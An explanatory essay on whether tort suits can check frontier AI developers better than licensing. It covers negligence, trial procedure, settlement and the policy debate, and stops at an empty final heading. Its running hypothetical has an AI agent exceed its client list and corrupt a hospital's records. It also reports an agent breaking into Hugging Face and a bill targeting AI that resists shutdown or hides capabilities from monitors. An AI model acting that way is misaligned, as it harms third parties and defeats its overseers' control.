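# Tort liability as a check on frontier AI developers: what courts and juries can and cannot do

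## How does a tort case work, and who decides it?

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them. A tort is any civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a car crash caused by careless driving, a punch or a botched operation. The person who sues is the plaintiff, the person or company sued is the defendant, and the usual remedy is money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate the injured, to deter conduct that may injure others, and to punish.

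Tort suits are discussed as an alternative or supplement to directly regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Statutes that single out these companies usually define them by the computing power they use in training, or by their spending or revenue. Under a licensing system, a company would need a government agency's permission before training or releasing a model, much as an American drug maker needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling a new drug. The agency would set its conditions in advance and could refuse permission. A court generally acts only after someone brings a case, and by then the harm has usually happened.

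In a hypothetical case, a security firm in Texas pays a developer in California for access to its newest model. The firm runs the model as an agent, meaning software that carries out a long task on its own, to probe clients' networks for weaknesses. The agent goes beyond the client list, breaks into the computers of an Ohio hospital that has had no dealings with either company, and corrupts the records system. The hospital spends $4 million rebuilding its servers and loses $6 million in cancelled operations.

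### What the hospital has to prove

The rules for the hospital's claim are mostly state law. Judges made most of them case by case, although the Congressional Research Service notes that state legislatures and Congress have begun to add statutes. Courts in Ohio and California may therefore answer the same question about an AI developer differently, and neither has to follow the other.

The ordinary claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the hospital suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the hospital must first show that the break-in would not have happened without the breach. The claim fails if the agent would have got through even with the safeguards a careful developer would have fitted. The link must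 also be direct enough to justify holding the developer responsible, which usually depends on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen this sort of harm. Lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause, and the developer would strongly contest it here because the security firm chose the task and ran the software.

The case can also fail on the injury element. Courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for pure economic loss, such as lost revenue that doesn't result from injury to a person or property. The hospital's lawyers would start with the $4 million for the servers, try to show that the server damage caused the $6 million loss from cancelled operations, and expect a dispute over whether corrupted data counts as property damage.

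Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. The textbook example is blasting with explosives. Products liability is the most familiar branch of strict liability. A commercial seller is liable if its product was defective when sold and the defect caused the injury, and the plaintiff generally doesn't need to prove carelessness. The defect can be a flawed design, a manufacturing error in a particular unit, or a missing warning. Courts justify the rule partly by reasoning that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, better than an injured consumer can. How far either rule applies to AI models is still disputed.

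If the hospital wins, compensatory damages cover its loss, up to the full $10 million if it proves every item. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but these require much worse conduct than carelessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who wants courts to use them against AI companies, said in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that current law requires malice or recklessness. Punitive awards have been uncommon and mostly small. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs found that plaintiffs had sought punitive damages in 9 percent of the state tort trials they won in 2005, and that the median punitive award was $55,000.

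The prospect of paying damages should change the developer's behavior long before any hospital sues. Suppose a monitoring system would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the developer expects to pay for such break-ins, the system saves it an average of $400,000 a year and is worth buying at any price below that. If the developer expects never to pay, the savings go entirely to other people. Weil explains in economic terms that releasing a model creates risks for people who neither make nor buy it, and that the product's price leaves out those risks unless the developer is liable for them. The developer saves the full $400,000 only if victims always sue and win. If they collected damages only half the time, the system would be worth $200,000 a year to the developer, although it would still prevent $400,000 of harm.

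### From complaint to verdict

The hospital starts the case by filing a complaint, which sets out what happened, why the defendants are responsible and what the hospital wants from them. No official has to approve it. The hospital also chooses whom to sue, and here it would name both companies, a choice that can be worth millions. If a jury put 70 percent of the fault on the security firm and 30 percent on the developer, the hospital could collect the whole $10 million from the developer in states with joint and several liability. The developer could then seek $7 million from the firm. In states that divide liability by fault, the developer would owe only $3 million.

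The hospital could file in state court. It could also file in federal court, because the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000, which meets the rule given on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. If a case is filed in state court, the defendant can usually move it to federal court. The federal judge would still apply state tort law. Procedure differs from state to state, but the main stages are much the same.

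The defendants generally have 21 days to answer. The developer would probably first file a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts), which the judge alone rules on. The judge assumes the hospital's account of the facts is true and considers whether the law would give it any remedy. The developer would argue that it owed no duty to a hospital it had never dealt with. The judge decides whether a duty exists because that is a question of law, while the jury decides whether the developer breached it because that is a question of fact. If the judge grants the motion, the hospital may never see any of the developer's internal documents.

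If the motion fails, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer the lawyers' questions under oath in depositions. The hospital's lawyers would want the developer's safety tests, its logs of what the agent did, and any messages its engineers exchanged about break-ins before the release. The lawyers decide what to ask for, and the judge settles disputes over their requests. Little of this reaches the public directly, because reporters have no right to attend depositions and the material enters the trial record only if a party introduces it at trial. After discovery, either side may ask the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no real dispute of fact remains and the law clearly favors one side.

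Few jurors could tell from a log file whether a careful developer would have caught the agent's behavior, so both sides hire experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court read the federal rule on expert witnesses to require federal judges to examine an expert's qualifications and methods before the expert can testify. The jury then decides which of the remaining experts to believe. If the judge excludes a hospital's only expert on causation, the hospital will probably lose the case without a trial.

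At trial the judge rules on what evidence the jury may hear and explains the law to it. The jury decides whether the defendant is responsible and, if so, how much it must pay, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. Federal civil juries have six to twelve members, drawn at random from the district's citizens, and their verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. Jurors should find for the hospital if they think its claim is even slightly more likely true than not, a far lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. Once the hospital has presented its witnesses, the developer can ask the judge to end the case on the ground that the hospital hasn't offered enough evidence for an essential element of its claim. If both sides give up their right to a jury, the judge decides the whole case.

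That right comes from the Seventh Amendment, in force since 1791, which covers suits for money damages of the kind the old English common-law courts heard. The Supreme Court has not extended it to the states, so it binds only the federal courts. Most state constitutions contain a similar guarantee, according to *Seventh Amendment* (2022) in the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the Constitution. The Seventh Amendment does not cover suits for injunctions, so if the hospital wanted only an order forbidding the developer to let customers run such agents, a judge would decide alone. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended juries by arguing that judges, left to themselves, would often show "an involuntary bias towards those of their own rank and dignity."

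Federal agencies, unlike tort courts, can sometimes decide cases without a jury. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Supreme Court unanimously let a federal workplace-safety agency find violations and impose penalties without one. The Court narrowed that permission in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which gave defendants the right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. Even so, a jury would almost certainly never review a licensing agency's refusal to license a model.

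### After the verdict

Suppose the jury finds for the hospital and awards $16 million in compensation, although the evidence supports only $10 million. The trial judge can set aside a verdict that goes against the law or the evidence and order a new trial. The judge can also let the hospital choose between accepting the lower figure and trying the case again. If the jury awards too little, a federal judge can only order a new trial, because the Supreme Court held in *Dimick v. Schiedt* (1935) that federal judges cannot deny a plaintiff a new trial on condition that the defendant agree to pay more. Judges also enforce further constitutional limits on punitive awards.

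Either side can then appeal. Appellate judges decide questions of law for themselves, but the Seventh Amendment limits their power to reexamine a jury's findings of fact. In 1968 the Supreme Court corrected an appeals court that had overridden a jury on whether a dock-loading company had acted reasonably in failing to prevent an injury to one of its workers. The Court held that the question was for the jury to decide. According to the Constitution Annotated, a federal appeals court may still enter judgment against a verdict on the same terms as a trial judge, and it may review a trial judge's refusal to reduce an excessive award, though only for abuse of discretion. Ohio's supreme court has the final say on the content of Ohio tort law.

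### Most cases end before a jury sits

Very few plaintiffs reach a verdict. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* shows that 407,379 federal civil cases ended in the year to September 30, 2025, and only 1,681 of them, or 0.4 percent, reached trial. Juries heard 1,182 of those trials. In 1990 the share reaching trial was 4.3 percent, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. Mass litigation probably accounts for many of the 162,125 recent cases in one category, personal-injury suits between residents of different states, but leaving that category out raises the share only to about 0.6 percent. Jury verdicts are nearly as rare in state courts. *How Low Can They Go?*, a compilation of 2024 court statistics by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, found that juries resolved between 0.14 percent of tort cases in Rhode Island and 2.3 percent in Minnesota, among the sixteen states with usable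 figures.

The often-repeated settlement rate of 95 percent is too high because it counts every case that doesn't go to trial as settled, including those a judge dismissed. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trained a language model to classify the docket entries of about 347,000 federal civil cases from 2016 and 2017, excluding consolidated mass litigation, and found that the parties had resolved about 57 percent of them in full or in part. Tort cases seem to settle more often than most. Barkai and Kent, in *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation*, found that Hawaii's courts had a settlement rate of 88 percent for torts and closer to 50 percent for most other civil cases.

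The hospital and the developer can settle before the suit, during the trial or, as the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* points out, after the verdict. The amount depends on what they expect a judge and jury to do. If both sides give the hospital a 40 percent chance of winning $10 million, the claim is worth $4 million on average. If a trial would cost each of them another $1 million, both gain from settling for anything between $3 million and $5 million. A ruling that raises the hospital's chances to 60 percent raises that range to $5 million to $7 million. This is one reason many cases settle soon after a judge refuses to dismiss them, a pattern that Alexander and colleagues cite from earlier research.

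Delay can also lead a plaintiff to settle. The median federal case that ended in a trial took 30.7 months from filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*, and a hospital with servers to pay for may prefer less money sooner. A settlement usually leaves open who was at fault, and its terms often stay private, so the next hospital may learn very little from it.

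## Do courts and juries concentrate less power than a licensing agency?

Many opponents of AI safety rules object mainly to who would enforce them. If advanced AI comes to determine economic and military strength, an official who can block a model's release holds a share of that strength. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration with this power could extract concessions from developers, because they would need its approval to earn revenue. It might begin with concessions that serve the public and later demand ones that restrict speech. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that licensing also protects established companies, which can absorb the cost of approval far more easily than startups.

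The charge gained a concrete example in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. The department lifted it on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that outsiders do not know what made the models too dangerous or what later made them safe enough.

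The episode is awkward for people who oppose any licensing law, because the administration stopped the models with powers it already had. No licensing agency existed in June, and the White House's own executive order on frontier AI disclaimed any licensing regime. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval, but he concedes that a system written by Congress would at least have required published reasons and a way to appeal.

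### How liability spreads authority

Defenders of liability reply that tort law can make developers careful without giving any official this kind of control. A court can't act until someone brings it a case, so a judge can't block a model's release on their own initiative. A person who faces a particular injury can ask for an injunction before the harm occurs. But the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, and a general fear that a model might one day help a terrorist would rarely be enough.

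A private party usually starts a tort case. In the example of the Ohio hospital whose records an AI agent corrupted, the hospital decides whether to sue. An agency friendly to the developer could ignore the hospital's complaint, and a hostile one could investigate the developer for reasons unrelated to the hospital, but neither can make the hospital sue or stop it from suing.

Many different people also decide these cases, and they change from case to case. The federal system has 94 district courts, and each state has its own courts. Jurors serve for only one case. A company can offer a regulator a well-paid job after government service, but it can't cultivate jurors in advance because it doesn't learn their names until the morning of the trial.

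Mistakes by courts and juries are easier to contain than an agency's. The developer can challenge a bad verdict before the trial judge and on appeal. Even if the verdict stands, it directly binds only the parties, and another jury may decide the next case differently. An agency's refusal to license a model would apply to every customer in the country.

Winning over a single court therefore does little for a company that wants to escape responsibility. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that many courts in many states are probably harder to influence than one central agency. They think tort law can still be influenced. Rich companies can press their case in several states, and industry groups have long lobbied for "tort reform," meaning statutes that make suits harder to win or less valuable.

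### What the AI Kill Switch Act would let one official do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, now before Congress, would give one office the power to order an AI model shut down after something goes wrong. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold that power and act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It wouldn't create a licensing agency, because companies could still release models without permission.

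The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. One type is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The others require no injury: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of a capability from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

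The hospital's $10 million loss falls far below the damage threshold, but the Secretary could still treat the break-in as a loss of control. The definition of loss of control includes a system that disobeys its operator in a context related to critical infrastructure, and the agent attacked a hospital that wasn't on the client list. If the developer met the size tests, the Secretary could then order the model shut down for every customer. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement.

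The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. No jury would take part. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from public-records requests. Each year, the Secretary would also revise by rule the definitions of the companies and systems the act covers, and so would help decide how far the power to shut models down reached.

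The bill is clearly faster than tort law, since the Secretary could stop the agent within days, while the hospital could wait years for a trial. But tort law covers more situations. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questioned whether the bill would cover that incident, because it began inside an internal test of an unreleased model and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Hugging Face wouldn't have to meet any such definition to sue for negligence. On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended in January.

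### Where courts concentrate power too

A plaintiff who wants to change a company's behavior may need only one strict court, while a company that wants leniency needs most courts to go easy on it. In *BMW v. Gore*, an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it. BMW's national policy was not to disclose repairs that cost 3 percent of a car's price or less. The jury awarded the doctor $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, and BMW promptly began disclosing all repairs nationwide. Alabama's supreme court cut the punitive damages to $2 million. In 1996, after BMW had changed its policy, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the reduced award, partly because one state may not punish a company for conduct that is lawful in others.

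An AI developer has even more reason to respond nationally because it usually trains one model and serves it everywhere. A safeguard it adopts because of an Ohio verdict will normally reach users in Oregon. A verdict can also carry over into later cases. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a federal judge may stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it has already lost to someone else. A developer that wins its first case can't hold the next plaintiff to that result, because that plaintiff hasn't yet had a day in court. Power becomes more concentrated still when courts consolidate thousands of similar cases before one judge.

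Private lawyers have a good deal of power over which dangers reach a court. In injury cases they usually work for a share of the award or settlement, so they look for large losses, clear evidence and a defendant who can pay. They would gladly take the hospital's case, but they would probably turn away one person who lost $300 to an AI-written scam. If an AI agent nearly shut down a power grid but hurt nobody, they would have no client, while an agency could investigate the next day.

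The independence that protects juries from influence also leaves them unaccountable. If voters dislike what the Secretary of Homeland Security does, they can elect a president who will appoint someone else, and Congress can question the Secretary or repeal the power. Jurors generally give no reasons for a verdict and never have to defend it. Federal judges hold office for life. Many states elect their judges, which makes them answerable to voters but also lets companies and trial lawyers fund their campaigns. Judges and jurors also have no special knowledge of AI, so a developer could face a costly verdict from people who have misunderstood its technology.

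Tort liability's most serious weakness is in checking the government's own use of AI. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a government only if it consents. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over negligence by federal employees. A judge decides those cases without a jury and can't award punitive damages. The act also excludes claims about officials' policy choices and about combat in wartime. Someone injured because an agency chose to rely on a faulty AI system might have no claim, even where a private company making the same choice would have to pay.

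Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, wants liability at the center of AI policy but concedes that suits would do little to restrain governments, even if they gave up their immunity, because officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. Liability would also lose much of its force over frontier development if the government took over the leading companies. He suggests that other ideas will be needed, such as "law-following AI," systems designed to obey the law even when their users would prefer otherwise. A licensing agency might not restrain the government's own use of AI either, but tort suits are weakest against the state, which is a problem for people who favor courts because they fear state control of AI.

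### Tocqueville on the jury

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, argued in the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835) that the jury is above all a political institution and should be judged as one. Laws depend on the power to punish those who break them, he reasoned, so whoever judges the offenders really governs. The jury gives that power to citizens, and Tocqueville compared it to the right to vote as a way for the people to rule. His argument doesn't depend on whether juries make better decisions than officials.

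He cared most about civil juries. Few people expect to stand trial for a crime, but anyone may end up in a lawsuit, so citizens pay attention to how civil cases turn out. He thought serving on these juries taught people to respect rights, to judge a neighbor as they would want the neighbor to judge them, and to take responsibility for public affairs. On this view, a jury that decides whether a developer took reasonable care lets ordinary people make a binding decision about a technology that a few companies control, which even a competent regulator can't do.

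Tocqueville's account also presents difficulties for anyone who relies on it here. He was sure that jury service benefited jurors but admitted that he didn't know whether it benefited litigants, who in this case would include victims of AI accidents. He also thought that the civil jury strengthened judges, because jurors look to the judge for guidance in complicated cases. Jurors would probably depend on the judge more than most in a trial about how a developer trained its model. Few civil cases now reach a jury, so few people receive the education he admired in jury service.

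### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked the narrower question of whether liability or safety rules set in advance control risk better for what they cost. He found that the answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

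Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. Suppose two developers could each run an extra safety test for $3 million. The test would prevent $10 million of expected harm from one model and $1 million from the other, but a regulator can't tell the models apart. Requiring both tests produces a net gain of $5 million, and requiring neither produces none. If the developers know their own risks and expect to pay for all the harm they cause, only the first runs the test, and the net gain is $7 million.

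Frontier developers know more about their models than officials do, but they may not know enough for liability to work as it does in the example. Lyons, who opposes licensing, observes that developers with full access to their own models still can't predict or eliminate false answers. He therefore doubts that the government could certify a model as safe, but this is an equally good reason to doubt that a developer could calculate the damages it should expect to pay. Shavell acknowledged that regulators may do better where learning about a risk takes special effort or expertise. An AI agency could also compare test results from every company, while each developer sees mainly its own.

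Regulation works better than liability when a developer could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, which is worth $1 billion to society. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion in damages would gain only $50 million from the safeguard, so it would refuse to buy it for $60 million. A regulator could require it. Weil thinks punitive damages for smaller accidents could close much of the gap between the developer's gain and society's.

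A company that expects to escape many lawsuits will spend too little on precautions such as the hospital developer's monitoring system. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a thief who uses an AI system to steal the bank login of a victim who may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. They add that nobody can easily sue over harms spread across society, such as interference in an election.

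Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects many AI harms to be easier to trace than harms from climate change, where nobody can link a particular flood to a particular ton of carbon dioxide. In his example of a harm that liability would still miss, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its rushed product injures someone. Meta's decision raised the risk, but the injured person couldn't realistically sue Meta for it. Traceability therefore favors liability for a break-in at a hospital, where investigators will look for the source, and regulation for thousands of small frauds.

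Shavell thought administrative costs usually favored liability, because courts spend money only when harm occurs, while inspectors must also visit careful companies. That advantage is smaller for frontier AI. Overseeing a handful of developers would be cheap compared with inspecting every factory in a country, and lawsuits against them would be among the most expensive to try. Lyons's worry about startups matters less if a law applies only above a high threshold, such as the Kill Switch Act's $500 million in revenue.

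Liability also has costs outside the courtroom. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that a broad form of strict liability would greatly increase duplicate insurance, where more than one policy covers the same injury. If the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety, the rule would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

Shavell concluded that knowledge and administrative cost generally favor liability, that the chance that injurers can't pay or will escape suit favors regulation, and that a combination is often best. For frontier AI, his factors favor leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and setting rules in advance for possible catastrophes. His factors don't include the danger that officials will abuse the power to set those rules. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists the effect on the concentration of power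 among seven factors lawmakers should consider. Anyone who adds this factor to Shavell's comparison has to decide how much extra risk of catastrophe to accept to keep power dispersed.

### The Lawfare exchange

Two 2024 articles in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, set out the disagreement. In May, van der Merwe and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argued for giving tort law a supporting role. They wrote that if forced to choose between regulation and tort law, "we should probably choose the former." Tort law could fill the gap until regulation arrived, then reinforce the rules, because courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

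They doubted that courts could develop clear rules about AI quickly enough, since suits take years and most settle without a ruling. They also worried that the threat of damages would restrain the wrong companies. Suppose five developers build equally dangerous models and four estimate the danger correctly. The fifth wrongly thinks its model is safe, so it expects to pay no damages and releases it. A rule requiring certain precautions would bind all five, whatever they believed.

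Weil replied in August that tort law should be the centerpiece, with other policies filling its gaps. His main reason was that developers impose risk on other people without paying for it. He argued that a regulator would find this risk as hard to estimate as a jury would, and would have to estimate it before a failure had revealed something about the system's dangers. Safety rules can require companies to use known methods, but no one yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Strict liability would reward a developer for finding out.

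He conceded that judges might move too slowly and said legislatures should write the liability rules in advance. To deal with overconfident developers, he proposed compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself.

Requiring insurance for dangerous models weakens the claim that liability avoids concentrated control. Each such model would need someone's approval, although that would often be an insurance company's, and the developer could try another insurer. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, acknowledges that regulators would have to estimate the maximum harm a system was likely to cause before they could set its insurance requirement. An official could keep a model off the market by setting the requirement high enough,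 without ever refusing it a license. Weil calls the arrangement a bit of a hybrid. He also accepts that an approval system like the one for drugs might be needed as a backstop if smaller accidents are unlikely to give warning of a catastrophe.

Of the participants in the exchange, Ramakrishnan has since changed his position the most. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that a main task of regulation, perhaps the most important one for now, was to help the public and policymakers understand the risks of frontier AI. By 2026, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argued that regulation in advance was urgent because dangerous capabilities were now emerging, and he called liability by itself "not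 only inadequate but in certain respects perverse."

He calls it perverse because it can discourage developers from investigating danger. If the hospital's developer had tested its agent and seen it stray beyond a client list, the hospital's lawyers could use the results to show that the developer knew. A developer that never ran the test would have no results to hand over. Even under strict liability, a company gains if nobody discovers that its model caused an injury. Ramakrishnan considered extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and personal liability for their directors, but doubted that either would be enough. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have legal power to check what developers do.

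Weil continued to defend liability in *The case for AI liability* (2025), arguing that it suits a field where experts disagree deeply, because the public doesn't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave that February, describes liability as "the central pillar of AI governance."

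Ramakrishnan's objection is hard for Weil to dismiss, since a jury can punish a near miss only if someone finds out about it. But his remedy doesn't require an official who can forbid a model. Inspectors could have the right to see a developer's tests and incident reports and a duty to disclose what they found, while courts decided who paid. An official with only those powers could do far less damage than one who could withhold a license, and the hospital's lawyers would have better evidence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would spread the job further by having private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers that volunteer. In exchange, those developers would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models, so the hospital might lose its claim against the developer if a customer had caused the break-in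 on purpose.

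## When is an AI developer liable under existing law?

Protection from tort suits is worth little to a developer unless it would otherwise lose some of them. In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers already face considerable liability risk, particularly if they don't follow the industry's leading safety practices. They also stressed that the law was uncertain because courts had barely begun to apply it to AI models.

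Since then a few courts have ruled on chatbots and California has passed a statute on autonomous AI, but the law is broadly the same. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that negligence is still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Products liability may apply in some states, and strict liability for dangerous activities is mostly a proposal.

### Duty and breach

When a model injures someone or damages property, duty is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, as Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026). The Ohio hospital therefore doesn't need a contract with the developer. The developer has a better argument that corrupted records aren't physical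 harm.

Victims who lose only money have a harder time recovering damages. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a consumer. If a human salesman had done this, the consumer could sue him and his employer. But an AI model can't commit a tort because it isn't a legal person, and its developer generally has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so the consumer may not be able to recover anything under negligence law. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

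To assess breach, many lawyers start from a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm. In the hospital's case, the monitoring system the developer could have bought would have prevented $400,000 of expected harm a year. Leaving it out was negligent if it cost $150,000 a year but reasonable if it cost $600,000, in which case the hospital would bear its own loss. Jurors rarely see the formula, and the judge usually asks them what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

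Industry custom doesn't settle whether a developer was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received weather warnings, even though the industry had not generally adopted radios. But Weil thinks an AI developer that ran the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victims could rely on *The T.J. Hooper* to argue otherwise, but only if their expert could name a better safeguard that the developer could have used.

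Sometimes nobody knows a better safeguard, and the only careful choice is not to release the model. Weil argues that courts seldom examine such choices. After a car accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Ramakrishnan reads negligence more broadly. He argues that releasing a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself requires a stronger justification than releasing one that finds flaws in simple code, and that a jury can decide whether the developer had one. Much of their disagreement about strict liability follows from this question, which will stay open until courts have tried cases about release decisions.

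Ramakrishnan would also make breach easier to prove. Courts sometimes let jurors infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passerby. He would allow the same inference when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. The hospital could then get its case to a jury by showing that the agent broke into computers that weren't on its client list, without first identifying the engineer's mistake.

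### Cause, and the criminal in between

The hospital must also show that the developer's specific failure caused its loss. If the developer skipped a round of testing, the hospital has to show that the testing would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or held it back. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace a harmful action through the inner workings of a model.

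Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her side couldn't directly prove that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The appeals court held that when an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain injury, and that injury follows, a judge or jury may find that the act caused it. The same reasoning would help the hospital suing the AI developer if the developer had skipped a test for agents that stray from their targets.

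It wouldn't help a victim who can't tell which model an attacker used. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can log what customers do with it. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has no such record once others download them. Ramakrishnan points out that the riskier form of release can therefore make misuse harder to trace and leave the developer safer in court.

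A crime can break the chain of causation between a developer's carelessness and the harm, even when everyone knows which model was involved. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railroad's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline, and a man lit a match that set off an explosion. The court held that the railroad would be liable if he had struck the match carelessly but not if he had done it maliciously, because the railroad didn't have to anticipate a crime. Courts have since moved away from this strict rule. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant attacked by an intruder in a hallway, because the landlord knew of repeated crimes in the building and had let its security decline. Under the modern approach, a crime generally doesn't break the chain if the risk of such a crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless.

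Suppose a criminal, instead of the security firm, bought access to the agent and used it to hold the hospital's records for ransom. If the developer left out a safeguard meant to stop such customers, the criminal's act should not break the chain of causation, because the attack is the danger the safeguard addressed. If the developer's only lapse was failing to check the model's medical advice, the claim fails because the attack is unrelated to that lapse.

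Developers' safety reports make it harder for them to call misuse unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's statement in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and its report in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. But judges can still rule that a developer owed no duty. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have valid licenses. Ramakrishnan also doubts that any court would hold a developer liable merely because its model taught a beginner to code so well that he could rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The RAND report describes misuse as a major source of exposure but predicts that its treatment will vary by state.

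Some people in the industry think developers should never be liable for what others do with a general-purpose model. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, though he accepts that courts may need to limit developers' duty so that they don't withdraw useful features.

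A hospital that proves every element of its claim against an AI developer may still collect little. If its damages are $10 million and the jury puts 90 percent of the fault on a criminal whom the police never find, the developer owes only $1 million in a state that strictly divides liability by fault. Some states avoid this result by refusing to let a careless defendant shift blame to the criminal it should have guarded against.

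### "The AI did it"

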